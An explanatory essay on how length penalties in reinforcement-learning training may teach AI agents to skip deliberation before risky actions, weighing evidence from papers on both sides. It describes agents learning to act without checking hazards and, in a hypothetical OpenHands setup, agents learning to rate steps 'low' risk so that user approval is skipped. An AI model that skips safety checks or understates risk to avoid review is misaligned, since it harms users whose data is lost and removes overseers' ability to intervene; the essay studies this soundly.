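# Length penalties that reward agents for judging steps routine

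## How training puts a price on an agent's reasoning

Large language models write text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. Most current models are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, trying an approach, checking it and sometimes changing course. This tends to improve the answer, but the developer pays for computation on every token and the user waits while the model writes. Developers therefore train models to reach their answers in fewer tokens, usually with a length penalty, a part of the training reward that falls as the model uses more tokens.

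Much of the published work on length penalties concerns maths problems, where a wrong answer harms nobody. Developers now use these penalties on agents too. An agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools (programs that open a file, run a command or search the web), reading the results and acting again. An agent can destroy data or spend money by mistake, and a length penalty discourages some of the reasoning it would use to work out what an action will do. Researchers disagree about whether the penalty removes only unnecessary reasoning or also teaches agents to treat risky steps as routine. Few experiments have tested this directly in agents.

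### A task in four steps

Suppose a user asks an agent to point a software project at a new output directory and remove the old one. The agent lists the project's files, reads the settings file, edits it and deletes the old directory. Each of these is a step, a single turn in which the agent may reason before taking one action. The whole sequence of steps is a trajectory. The token counts below are invented, but their proportions are realistic enough, since commands are short and a reasoning agent writes mostly reasoning.

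| Action | Tokens in the action | What the reasoning might cover | Tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the files | 20 | Where to look first | 50 |
| Read the settings file | 20 | Which file holds the setting | 50 |
| Edit the settings file | 140 | How to make the change, what else depends on it | 500 |
| Delete the old directory | 20 | Whether anything still uses it, whether a copy exists | 400 |

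In total, the agent writes 1,200 tokens, 1,000 of them reasoning. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, a profile of a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, gives the model's price as $15 per million output tokens. At that rate the agent's writing costs 1.8 cents, including 0.6 cents for the reasoning before the deletion. That amount is negligible for one task, but over a million such tasks the check costs $6,000.

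Developers may also have to pay for reasoning again as input. Moonshot's developer guide for Kimi, *Use Reasoning Effort*, requires them to send back the model's earlier reasoning with each new request in a conversation that uses tools. Those tokens are billed at $3 per million, or $0.30 if the server still has them in its cache. Reasoning also delays responses. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes effort levels, which let a user or product set how much a model reasons, as a trade-off between more thinking and faster responses with fewer usage-limit hits.

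Reasoning comes directly before the action it concerns. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek reproduces its model's tool instructions, which tell the model to finish all its reasoning before any tool call when thinking is on, and to go straight to the call when thinking is off. GLM-5, another Chinese model, can also reason before every tool call, according to the machine-learning writer Raschka in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*. Deliberation is the reasoning before an action, including any check of the action's likely effects, and a routine step is one that the agent treats as needing no deliberation.

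### How a score becomes a habit

In reinforcement learning, the model tries the same task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Each attempt is called a rollout. In the simplest version, a rollout scores 1 if its result is correct (the answer matches the reference, or the code passes its tests) and 0 if it is wrong.

Much current training is group-relative, meaning that a rollout's score counts only in comparison with other rollouts on the same task. The best-known method of this kind is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes it as subtracting the group's average reward from each rollout's reward. The difference, called the advantage, determines the direction and size of the update. If three of four rollouts succeed, the average is 0.75, so each success gets an advantage of +0.25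 and the failure gets −0.75. If all four succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

*Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on training agents, explains that training usually gives a single reward at the end of the trajectory and applies the same advantage to every token the agent wrote. In the four-step task, the glance at the file list and the deliberation before the deletion would therefore get the same credit or blame.

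If training rewards only correctness, a correct answer earns the same reward at 50 tokens as at 2,000. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) argues that this is why some models write thousands of tokens where few would do.

### The standard formula

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, supplied the missing signal with a small change to the reward:

R = correct × (1 − α · σ(z))

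Here "correct" is 1 or 0, and z is the rollout's length minus the average length of the other correct rollouts on the same problem, divided by the standard deviation of those lengths. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) maps z to a value between 0 and 1, so that one extremely long rollout cannot outweigh the rest. The developer chooses α, which is at least 0 and less than 1, to set how strongly the reward favors brevity.

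Take four rollouts of the directory task, all of which pass the automatic test. Two contain the 400 tokens of deliberation before the deletion and run to 1,200 tokens. The other two skip it and run to 800. The average is 1,000 and the standard deviation 200, so z is +1 for the long rollouts and −1 for the short ones. With α at 0.2:

- long: 1 − 0.2 × 0.731 = 0.854
- short: 1 − 0.2 × 0.269 = 0.946

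The group average is 0.9, so the short rollouts have an advantage of about +0.046 and the long ones about −0.046. (Arora and Zanette compare each rollout with the average of the *others*, which changes these to about ±0.062.) The advantages are small, but on a task that the agent always completes, they would all be zero without the length term.

Under this formula, a correct rollout always scores higher than a wrong one. At α = 0.2, even the longest correct answer scores above 0.8, while a wrong answer scores 0 at any length. The formula compares lengths only within the same problem, so the standard is longer for problems that need long reasoning. Arora and Zanette tested the method only on maths. After 100 training steps, their larger model used about half as many tokens on grade-school problems with similar accuracy, and 16% fewer on competition problems with slightly better accuracy.

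The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) treats this as the simplest form of length penalty, and *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) still includes it in its comparison. The method has known weaknesses. For example, *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) argues that efficiency terms can distort group-relative scores.

### What exactly gets charged

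Developers have to choose what a length penalty counts when they train an agent, whereas a maths problem has only one stretch of reasoning and one answer. *Doing More with Less Tokens* (2026) distinguishes methods that shorten a single chain of reasoning from methods that penalise the tokens an agent accumulates over many turns, and notes that researchers have used the agent methods mostly on simple tasks such as web search.

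*FrogNano* (2026), a paper on a small coding agent, describes a length penalty on the whole trajectory. A successful run earns the full reward of 1 if the agent writes no more than N tokens in total. Beyond that, the reward is 1 − α · ln(n/N), where n is the number of tokens written and ln is the natural logarithm, so each additional token adds less to the penalty than the one before. Failed runs score 0 whatever their length, and a run that solves the task but hits a limit on context, turns or time scores 0.5. Before applying the length term, the developers discard any group whose rollouts all succeed or all fail. This rules out the situation in the worked example, where four successes differed only in length.

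A developer can also set a token budget for each turn. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), which trains a model to tutor students over several turns, gives each turn 512 tokens for thinking and 150 for visible text. Using twice the thinking budget halves a turn's reward factor. The final discount weights turns by their token counts, so many short turns cannot mask one long one. In the directory task, all four steps would fit within these budgets and the deliberation before the deletion would incur no penalty, whereas a trajectory penalty would count that deliberation together with every other token in the run.

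A hard token budget replaces the gradual penalty with a sudden one at a set limit. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a correct answer 1, a wrong one 0 and an overlong one −1, so running over the limit scores lower than being wrong. This reverses the ordering that Arora and Zanette were careful to preserve. Toggle, Moonshot's method in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), is milder. For some training iterations, it gives a correct answer over budget 0, but only on problems that the model already solves more often than a set threshold. It then lifts the limit for the next iterations so that the model keeps its ability to use long reasoning. Hard budgets can also apply after training. Raschka explains that Alibaba's Qwen3 supports a limit at which the software cuts off the reasoning and makes the model go on to its answer.

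The table applies these schemes to the directory task, with α set to 0.2 and a 1,000-token limit for schemes that need one for the whole run. Only the per-turn budgets are published values.

| Scheme | Reward without the deliberation (800 tokens) | Reward with it (1,200 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Relative length, Arora and Zanette | 0.946 | 0.854 |
| Trajectory total with a free allowance, *FrogNano* | 1 | 0.964 |
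| Budget for each turn, *The Assistance Dilemma* | no discount | no discount |
| Toggle's budgeted phase, *Kimi K2.5* | 1 | 0 |
| Hard budget, *Towards Flash Thinking* | 1 | −1 |

A model saves the most tokens by writing no reasoning. Qwen3's training includes examples with a full reasoning block and examples with an empty one, and a user setting decides which behaviour applies. A model could instead learn to choose for itself between thinking and acting directly. Raschka calls automatic effort selection the holy grail, and judges that OpenAI's attempt, GPT-5's Auto mode, was probably "more miss than hit". However, an agent can learn something close to that choice without anyone designing it. A trajectory penalty adds up the tokens of every step, and a reasoning block may be empty, so training can lower the total by emptying the blocks before some actions and leaving the others full.

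### Stakes and difficulty

If an agent thinks before only some actions, it matters whether it picks them by difficulty or by stakes. Difficulty is how likely the model is to get a step wrong, and stakes are how much harm follows if it does, so an easy step can still have high stakes.

Listing the files is easy, and a mistake there does no harm. Tracking down an obscure bug in a disposable copy of the project is hard, but the agent can try again after a wrong guess. Moving a company's live customer records into a new database format is hard, and an error can lose the records. Deleting the old directory is also easy, because the command is twenty tokens long and the agent will nearly always write it correctly, but if the directory held the only copy of something, nobody can recover it.

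Several methods adjust length penalties to a problem's difficulty. Arora and Zanette do this by comparing lengths only among answers to the same problem. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) eases the penalty on longer answers so that the model can put accuracy before brevity on hard questions. *Towards Flash Thinking* penalizes length more when more rollouts in the group were correct. With α at 0.2, one standard deviation of extra length brings a penalty of about 0.07 if two rollouts succeeded and 0.16 if eight did. Toggle's accuracy threshold serves a similar purpose.

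All of these methods estimate difficulty from the training runs, using how often the model succeeds or how long its successful attempts are. These measures don't capture stakes, so a deletion that works ninety-nine times in a hundred looks as easy as a simple sum. *DeepSeek-V4* comes closer to separating stakes from difficulty in its description of the model's effort modes. It describes the mode without reasoning as fast responses "based on habits or simple rules" and recommends the middle mode for uses that include "medium-risk decisions". This advice is for whoever picks the mode, and they pick it before the agent reaches the risky step.

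### What developers disclose

DeepSeek is the most explicit about applying a length penalty to agents. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists the rewards used for both reasoning and agent tasks: a rule-based score for the outcome, a length penalty, and a reward for keeping to one language. The paper gives no formula for the penalty. It also reports that Speciale, an experimental variant with a reduced length penalty, matched Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro and reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. This suggests that the ordinary penalty limited performance, but Speciale was also trained only on reasoning data and had extra material for mathematical proofs, so its results can't be attributed to the reduced penalty alone.

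For its next model, DeepSeek trained separate specialists for each effort mode, each with its own length penalty and context window, the amount of text the model can handle at once. It then trained one final model to imitate the specialists, so the final model can pick up habits that the length penalties gave them. The report again omits the penalty formula. Training can evidently push a model towards short reasoning even without a length penalty. When hardware trouble interrupts a rollout, restarting it from scratch would favour short rollouts, since they are more likely to finish before the next interruption, and the model would drift towards brevity. DeepSeek prevents this by saving every token as the model writes it.

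*Kimi K2.5* reports that Moonshot scores verifiable tasks, including agentic ones, by outcome and adds a "budget-control reward" to save resources. In a test on an earlier model, Moonshot found that Toggle cut output by 25 to 30% with a negligible effect on performance, and that redundant patterns, including "repeated verifications", declined. The report does not give the accuracy threshold, the percentile that sets the budget or the length of the phases. Its account of Toggle includes a test of transfer from maths and programming to other question sets, but no test of an agent deciding whether to act.

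According to Moonshot's summary of *Kimi K3* (2026), the successor's reinforcement learning explicitly included agentic tasks, alongside general and coding ones, at several effort levels. Raschka, who went through the full technical report, describes nine specialists, one for each of three effort levels in three areas: general tasks, general agents and coding agents. Moonshot trained the highest level first, with a generous token budget, and then lowered the budget to produce the other two. On simple verifiable tasks, an answer over budget scores −1, which is lower than the score for a wrong answer. Agentic tasks use a different reward, which Raschka does not give, so K3's agent training may or may not have a sharp drop in reward like the one in the table above. The model defaults to the highest effort level, according to Kimi's guide, so the tightest budgets apply only when users or their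 software ask for them.

Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer, increased the penalty on each token for its model Inkling when the instructions called for low effort. According to Raschka, it has not published the formula or the coefficients. Some developers penalise particular words. For the version of Mellum2 that answers without a separate reasoning block, the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reducing the reward for correct answers that contain markers of second thoughts such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm". Near the end of training, maths rollouts averaged 7.3 such words without the penalty and 0.6 with it. The developers exempted the thinking mode on maths and reasoning tasks.

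The large American laboratories disclose the least about this training. OpenAI has not explained how it trains the effort settings of its GPT-5 models. In a post that traced a decline in its coding agent Claude Code to three product changes, Anthropic lists model training first among its tools for reducing verbosity. It says it used all of these tools for Claude Opus 4.7 but does not describe the reward. This confirms that Anthropic trains for shorter output, but verbosity can mean long replies as well as long reasoning, so it is unclear how much the training affects the reasoning before a tool call.

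## The case that the price teaches agents to treat risky steps as routine

Under a length penalty, deliberating before a step lowers an agent's reward by using tokens and raises it by preventing some failures. Training strengthens whichever earns more reward on average, deliberating or skipping it. If the reward understates the harm a failure does, the agent can become careless, learning to skip deliberation that was well worth the tokens. The failure rates, length penalties and losses in the worked examples are illustrations, and nobody has measured them in a real agent.

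### When a check pays for itself

Suppose an agent gets a step wrong with probability p0 if it acts at once and with probability p1 if it deliberates first. Let L be the loss when the step goes wrong and c the price of the tokens, both in units of reward. Deliberation pays when

(p0 − p1) · L > c

The left side is the loss that deliberation prevents on average. Decision theorists apply the same rule to computation in general, which is worth doing if the improvement in the decision outweighs the time and resources it uses.

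Suppose p0 = 2%, p1 = 0.5% and the length penalty is 0.03, close to the penalty for the check before the deletion in the directory task under *FrogNano*'s formula. Deliberation prevents 1.5 failures per hundred attempts, so it breaks even at L = 0.03 / 0.015 = 2. A failed file read does no harm, so the agent should read the file without deliberating. Deleting a directory that may hold the only copy of a company's records might have L = 100, in which case deliberation reduces the expected loss by 1.5, fifty times the penalty.

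A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure cannot express that difference, because every failure loses the same 1 point. Deliberating before the deletion earns back 0.015 on average but incurs a penalty of 0.03. Skipping it is therefore the best policy under that reward, just as it is for the harmless read, and an agent that learns to skip has learned correctly.

Some harm never lowers the reward. A test that only checks whether the project still runs will pass even if the agent deleted a directory that held someone's only copy of their data. In training, L is then zero, so any length penalty above zero makes skipping the better policy.

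Under this rule, an agent trained this way would also decide when to deliberate by a step's difficulty, not its stakes. If every failure reduces the reward by the same amount, only the gap p0 − p1 varies from step to step. Suppose deliberation cuts the failure rate on the obscure bug in a disposable copy from 30% to 10%. The gain is 0.20, far more than 0.03, so the agent keeps reasoning there but no longer reasons before the deletion.

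### The same comparison with a relative penalty

Under Arora and Zanette's formula, the penalty for deliberation depends on how much the lengths of the correct rollouts vary. In the directory task, 400 extra tokens moved a rollout's relative length from −1 to +1. In a long trajectory, where the standard deviation might be 4,000 tokens, the same 400 would move it only from −0.05 to +0.05.

The average reward is the success rate times (1 − α · σ(z)). If α is 0.4, the highest value Arora and Zanette tried, and the failure rates are the same as before, skipping in the short task earns 0.98 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.269) = 0.875, and deliberating earns 0.995 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.731) = 0.704. The table shows the other cases. Where harm does not count, every rollout is graded as correct.

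| Relative length, without and with deliberation | Does the harm count? | Skipping earns | Deliberating earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and +1 | Yes | 0.875 | 0.704 |
| −1 and +1 | No | 0.892 | 0.708 |
| −0.05 and +0.05 | Yes | 0.789 | 0.791 |
| −0.05 and +0.05 | No | 0.805 | 0.795 |

Deliberating earns more reward than skipping deliberation only when the penalty on it is small and the harm lowers the reward, and even then the difference is just 0.002. In the short task the penalty is about 0.18, which only a failure that lowered the reward by about 12 could justify. In the long trajectory it is about 0.01, so the ordinary loss of reward for failing the task is enough to justify deliberating. Whether a length penalty makes agents careless therefore depends on how large the penalty is and which harms lower the reward.

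A length penalty can teach an agent to skip checks even though, under this formula, a correct rollout always scores higher than a wrong one. Arora and Zanette also prove that, in an idealized setting, the best policy under their penalty loses no accuracy, but the proof assumes that each prompt has a correct response and that the model can learn to give exactly that response. An agent about to delete a directory may not know whether anything still uses it. If deleting without checking is right in 98 cases out of 100 and wrong in two, training compares average scores over all 100, so the reward for shorter rollouts in the 98 can outweigh the two failures.

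There is some evidence that a length penalty can outweigh failures even when they lower the reward. *Think Dense, Not Long* tests a plain linear penalty on two small maths models, using problems that involved no actions with consequences. One model's average length on grade-school problems fell from 1,683 tokens to 421, and its accuracy fell from 81.2% to 76.1%, even though a wrong answer earned no reward. Its accuracy barely changed on a harder set and rose on two sets of competition problems. The other model lost accuracy on every set, but by far the most on the grade-school set, at almost ten points. Both models therefore lost the most accuracy on the easiest problems. The paper's more careful penalty avoided nearly all of this loss, so the result is stronger evidence against crude penalties than against length penalties in general.

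### Rare failures seldom enter the comparison

The arithmetic so far has used long-run averages, but group-relative training works from small samples, where the failures that matter most may hardly ever appear. Suppose skipping the check leads to harm once in a thousand attempts. A group of eight rollouts then has a 99.2% chance (0.999^8) of containing no failure, so only about one group in 125 contains one. In the other groups, every rollout succeeds, and deliberation affects the score only by lengthening the run.

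Without a length term, such a group would teach the agent nothing. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows mathematically that a length score added to the task reward enters the update with a fixed weight, even where the task reward barely separates the rollouts. It also shows that if the developer multiplies the two, as Arora and Zanette in effect do, the influence of length grows as the model gets better at the task. Pressure for brevity is then strongest on the steps where the agent rarely fails. *Think Dense, Not Long* deliberately creates this effect by multiplying its length penalty by the share of correct rollouts.

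GRPO can make this pressure much stronger because it usually divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the directory example, the advantages were +0.046 and −0.046 and the standard deviation was also 0.046, so the division turns them into +1 for the short rollouts and −1 for the long ones. A group with two successes and two failures of equal length would produce the same numbers, so training pushes the agent away from deliberating as strongly as it would push it away from failing.

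Lowering α doesn't help, because it shrinks the advantages and the standard deviation together. Arora and Zanette noticed this and left out the division. When they put it back as a test, length fell quickly and accuracy fell sharply. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), a review of GRPO and its variants, describes the same amplification of groups whose rewards barely differ. It lists several fixes, such as adding a small constant to the divisor or skipping the group. How much this matters for a commercial agent depends on implementation details that developers rarely publish.

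Easy tasks can also distort training under a hard limit. *DLER* (2025) describes a model that settled at about 2,000 tokens despite a 4,000-token limit, and attributes this to the weight of easy prompts the model could already solve. Choosing a better mix of prompts during training let the model use more of the limit. *FrogNano* discards groups in which every rollout succeeds, which removes the pressure from those groups but also prevents the agent from learning anything about checking from them.

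### Whether the average still comes out right

A defender of length penalties can reply that if a rare failure carries a large loss, the few groups of rollouts that contain one should move the agent strongly enough to outweigh all the others. This is correct when rewards are unnormalized. Suppose the failure rate is 0.1% without deliberation and 0.025% with it, each failure carries a loss of 100, and deliberating adds a length penalty of 0.03. Deliberation then reduces the loss by 0.075 on average, which is more than the penalty, so with enough rollouts the training signal will favor it.

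The reply works only if the reward subtracts 100 for the failure. If it subtracts 1, deliberation prevents an expected loss of only 0.00075, so skipping it earns more reward on average. More rollouts would only reinforce skipping, because the reward understates how bad the failure is.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes trouble even when the reward includes the full loss. Suppose four rollouts in a group of eight deliberate and four skip the check. If nothing goes wrong, each skipping rollout gets +1 and each deliberating one gets −1. If one skipping rollout fails with an enormous loss, it gets about −2.65, and the other seven, including the three that skipped the check and were lucky, get about +0.38 each. These values are practically the same whether the loss is 100 or 10,000.

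The summed advantages in the group with the failure favor deliberation less than half as strongly as those in a group without a failure favor skipping it. If half the rollouts always deliberate, and deliberation always prevents the harm, skipping would have to fail about one time in four before the average update favored deliberation, and increasing the loss would not lower that rate.

Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, found something close to this in agents. They gave agents ordinary requests in which a hidden fact occasionally made the obvious action harmful. The agent could check for the hazard by calling a verification tool or asking for permission, but each check slightly reduced its reward. On one of their benchmarks, CAPE-Bench, the hazard was present in 10% of episodes at deployment. The open model Qwen3-8B caused harm in 31.2% of the hazardous episodes before training and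 86.3% after GRPO training. OLMo-3-7B went from 34.4% to 86.1%. Both models also completed more of the hazard-free tasks after training, with Qwen3-8B rising from 64.8% to 85.9%.

In every harmful episode, the agent had acted without checking, yet skipping the check still earned a higher reward on average. Dong and colleagues then multiplied the negative rewards by four and by eight. Most hazardous episodes still ended in a violation, and where violations did fall, the agents weren't checking more often. They give the same explanation as the worked example, that groups in which nothing goes wrong keep discouraging the check, however large the penalty for a violation.

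This is the closest existing test of the argument, but it penalized the act of checking rather than length. Under a length penalty, an agent could in principle save reasoning tokens and still call a verification tool. The hazards in the test were also far more common than one in a thousand. If anything, that makes the result more worrying, because agents would have even less to learn from in training if hazards were rarer.

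Dong and colleagues also object to averaging itself. Most people would rather pay a small, certain cost than risk a rare disaster, even when the gamble is slightly better on average, which is why they buy insurance. Economists call the sure payment that someone would accept in place of a gamble its certainty equivalent, and for a cautious person it is below the gamble's average. An agent trained on average reward will therefore take risks that its user would refuse, even if the reward penalizes every loss by the right amount. This objection is weaker for a company running a million interchangeable jobs, which can absorb a few small failures, than for a user who could lose the only copy of a photo archive.

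### Three things the agent might learn

An agent might delete a directory without checking first for different reasons. It might falsely believe that the deletion is safe, in which case it would answer wrongly if asked. It might act out of habit, without forming any belief about the risk. Such an agent would answer correctly if asked, but nothing in its work prompts it to consider the risk. Or it might recognize the danger but skip the check because checking has tended to reduce its reward overall.

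A length penalty does not distinguish between these. If they save the same number of tokens and lead to the same action, they earn the same reward, and training will strengthen whichever is easiest for the model to learn from where it starts. The habit seems a strong candidate, since the agent only has to change when it starts reasoning and can keep what it knows about deletion.

Fang, Ma and Wang (2025), in *Thinkless*, show how small that change can be. Their model opens each answer with one of two control tokens, which commit it to a short answer or to long reasoning. A correct short answer earns 1, a correct long one earns slightly less, and a wrong answer earns −1. Under ordinary GRPO, the number of long responses fell below ten within 120 updates, and the model chose short answers for easy and hard questions alike. Fang and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's averaging of updates over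 a response's tokens, which weakened the control token's signal in long responses. Correcting this imbalance prevented the collapse, so the lower reward for long answers was not the only cause. The corrected model reasoned at length on every problem from a 2024 competition set but on only 13% of grade-school problems.

That is a good result for maths, and it shows that a model can learn when to think. But the model chooses its control token before reasoning, so it has to go by how the question looks. Training on about 40,000 maths problems taught it what a hard question looks like, though such training would not teach it to recognize an easy action with serious consequences. An agent deciding whether to deliberate before a deletion has a similar problem, because working out whether the deletion is dangerous is part of the deliberation it would skip.

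Agents can fail to use what they know about risk even without a length penalty. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested nine models in three ways on the same 328 situations. When they described a risky action in general terms, the models recognized the danger more than 98% of the time. When they showed the models a full record of an agent's actions, the average recognition rate fell to 78.2%. When they put each model in the situation just before the risky action and let it continue, it acted safely in 4.8% to 25.6% of cases, depending on the model.

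False beliefs might explain the roughly one-fifth of cases that the models misjudged when reading the record, but they can't explain most of the unsafe actions. The remaining explanations are habit and failure to check the risk, and the experiment doesn't separate them. The scores are low partly because Tang and colleagues built the test from runs in which agents had already done something risky. The models are also old now, and another language model simulated the tools.

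One result complicates the argument about length penalties. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, acted safely in only 15.6% of cases, but in 69.2% when its prompt included safety instructions. The model was evidently able to avoid many of these risks but usually didn't reason about them unprompted. If an agent never considers what an action might destroy when it deliberates, then p0 and p1 are nearly equal and a length penalty removes little protection. The argument applies most to agents that do check for such harm in their reasoning.

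### When the agent's own rating triggers the check

In some products, the agent's judgment of a step also determines whether a person reviews it. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025), a paper on an open-source framework for running coding agents, describes a built-in option in which the agent rates the risk of each tool call. If the rating is high, the default policy pauses the agent until the user approves or rejects the action.

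Suppose a developer trained an agent in this setup with a length penalty on the whole trajectory. The ratings "low" and "high" take about the same number of tokens, but after a "high" the agent may have to explain itself, accept a rejection and try another route, all of which adds tokens. Unless the harm from a wrong "low" reduces the reward by more than the saved tokens increase it, rollouts with low ratings score higher and training makes low ratings more common. The agent is then rewarded for judging steps routine, and its ratings can drift downwards even if the steps are no safer.

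The same break-even rule applies. If a high rating leads to extra tokens penalized by 0.03 and prevents 1.5 failures per hundred steps, an honest high rating increases the expected reward only when the penalty for a failure is greater than 2. Getting this balance wrong has worse consequences here, because an agent that has learned to write "low" removes the user's check as well as its own. If the agent only skipped its own deliberation, it could still mark the deletion as high-risk and leave the decision to the user.

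No published experiment has trained an agent under exactly these conditions. The pressure disappears if the training environment has no approval step or if pausing carries no penalty. OpenHands also no longer has to rely on the agent's rating alone. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, OpenHands now offers rule-based analyzers as well, including one for catastrophic deletions, and can act on the most severe rating.

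### The same trade-off in robots and people

The closest formal model of this choice comes from robotics. In *When Should a Robot Think?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small controller to decide, at each step, whether a robot should act or first consult a language model. The controller earns a reward of 1 when the robot delivers an object, loses 0.5 for each failed action, and loses reward in proportion to the delay. In the abstract version of the task, consulting the language model multiplies the chance of failure by (1 − ηu), where u measures uncertainty, such as how often recent actions have failed, and η is a constant that sets how effective thinking is.

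The reward takes failures into account, and the controller learned to consult the model selectively. On one set of simulated tasks it succeeded 82.3% of the time, compared with 85.4% for a robot that consulted the model at every step and 45.2% for one that never did. It consulted the model 7.4 times per episode instead of 50. This supports the view that penalizing thinking mostly removes unnecessary thinking.

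The model contains no measure of stakes. A failed action carries the same 0.5 penalty whether the robot misses its grip on a box or smashes what is inside. If uncertainty is measured by recent failures, a step that has gone well lately has an uncertainty u near zero, so thinking about it has almost no effect and skipping it is correct by construction. That would include a deletion that has worked a hundred times in a row. The controller also consulted less when Liu and colleagues cut the remaining budget partway through a task, with consultations falling from 11.3 to 7.6 per episode and success from 87.6% to 74.9%. A heuristic controller that kept consulting at its old rate did worse, at 61.8%.

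People save time in similar ways at work. In *The ETTO Principle*, the safety researcher Hollnagel (2013) calls this the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. People almost always balance the time spent preparing an activity against the time spent doing it, using rules of thumb such as "Normally OK, no need to check". In air traffic control, for example, a clipped radio message takes about 3.0 seconds and the standard wording 4.7. At a busy airport with 700 transmissions an hour, saving even one second on each frees 11 minutes. Developers have a similar incentive to shorten an agent's reasoning.

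Hollnagel also cites a saw operator, described in a 1931 book on industrial accidents, who pushed boards past the blade with his fingers instead of a push stick. He did this more than 1,500 times without injury before he lost a thumb. A run of 1,500 safe cuts is compatible with an injury rate as high as one in 500, so his record could not show that the shortcut was safe. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* describes how people who learn about a rare harm from experience tend to behave as if it were less likely than it is, because small samples seldom contain it. Even an experienced doctor can do this if a few recent cases influence them more than the rest of their career. A group of eight rollouts is also a small sample, but training draws a great many such groups and, with the right reward, can combine the evidence from them.

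Hollnagel regards trading thoroughness for efficiency as normal and necessary, and does not conclude that people should stop taking shortcuts. He says that people get blamed for efficiency only when hindsight shows that they should have been thorough. In his book on the trade-off, he attributes bad outcomes to the same processes that produce successes. If that holds for agents, one lost directory doesn't prove that training penalized the check too heavily. Judging the penalty also requires counting the runs in which the agent skipped the check and nothing went wrong, and the reasoning it saved on each of them.

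## The case that a well-made penalty removes only wasted reasoning

An agent can usually skip deliberation without a bad result. Defenders of length penalties can argue that most of that deliberation had no effect on the agent's decisions, so the agent can lose that part without becoming careless. On this view, a well-made penalty would leave an agent making the same decisions in fewer words, and the drops in accuracy that critics point to came from crude early methods, which researchers have since improved.

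### Longer reasoning can make answers worse

*Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (Dai, Liu and Si, 2025) gives an example of harmful overthinking, the term researchers use for excess reasoning. Sam and Harry split 100 feet of fence, Harry gets 60 feet more than Sam, and the model must work out how much is left over for Sam. The open model Qwen3-8B wrote 6,091 tokens, concluded that the question was probably misworded and answered 0. After training with GRPO-λ, the paper's selective length penalty, it wrote 1,638 tokens and correctly answered 20. An ordinary length penalty made the model almost as brief, at 1,690 tokens, but it still answered 0, so brevity alone didn't correct the mistake.

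*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* tests the idea more systematically by training three small models repeatedly, changing only the kind and strength of the length penalty, and comparing accuracy with average length. In many cases accuracy rose with length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. On competition problems from 2024, the best penalized version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000. One of the models showed the same pattern on programming problems. A smaller Qwen model was an exception and did as well or slightly better without a penalty.

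They also looked at why accuracy fell. For each problem they sampled many answers and noted the most common one. As reasoning got longer, the most common answer was right on more problems, but individual attempts differed from it more often, which made any single attempt less reliable.

An agent usually acts on a single attempt, so this favors shorter reasoning. But for an important deletion, a developer could have the model reason several times and follow the majority answer, and then the version that reasons longer might do better. So how much reasoning is wasted depends partly on how the developer uses it.

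### How researchers repaired the early penalties

Even if some reasoning is useless, a penalty has to remove only that part. Dai and colleagues show that a penalty can fail to do this. They trained Qwen3-8B with essentially Arora and Zanette's formula, with α set to 0.2, but kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which Arora and Zanette had left out. At first, answers shrank to 55% of their original length while average accuracy on five benchmarks stayed at 81.9%. With more training, accuracy fell to 68.5%.

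The damage was very uneven. On grade-school problems, the model went from 2,370 tokens to 250 and lost less than one point of accuracy, so about nine-tenths of its reasoning there was dispensable. On the 2024 competition problems it went from 15,326 tokens to 2,037, and accuracy fell from 74.1% to 32.1%. (In *Think Dense, Not Long*, the easiest problems suffered most, so the pattern depends on the model and the penalty.)

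Their remedy, GRPO-λ, penalizes length only on questions the model already answers well. The model attempts each question 16 times. Training ranks the questions in a batch by how many attempts were right and applies the length penalty only to the top fifth. On the rest, an attempt earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The resulting model averaged 83.4% with slightly more than half the original tokens.

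*DLER*, a paper from NVIDIA, blames the training algorithm more than the penalty for lost accuracy. Its penalty is a simple length limit, and answers that exceed it earn no reward. At the start of training, every attempt failed on nearly half of the questions, mostly because the answers ran over the limit, so the model learned nothing from those questions. The cut-offs also made the group-relative scores noisy, and GRPO's cap on the size of updates often suppressed learning on words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which tend to open a new line of reasoning. With these problems corrected, a seven-billion-parameter model cut its output by more than 70% and recovered its accuracy. More elaborate penalties then gave finer control over the trade-off between length and accuracy but did not improve it. If NVIDIA's researchers are right, many of the early collapses are weak evidence against length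 penalties themselves.

Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Shorten After You’re Right*, call their version a lazy penalty because it stays off unless three conditions hold:

- The answer is correct.
- The model's accuracy on the current batch is close to the best it has reached so far.
- The answer is longer than the shortest correct one by more than a set tolerance.

A correct answer within the tolerance earns a bonus of 0.5, whatever its exact length. Beyond it, the bonus is

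0.5 − (l − l_min) / (l_max − l_min)

where l is the answer's length and l_min and l_max are the lengths of the shortest and longest correct answers to the same question. The second condition is there because a model may need long attempts to discover how to solve a problem at all. When Yuan and colleagues applied an ordinary penalty from the start, answers quickly became very short and accuracy became unstable or fell.

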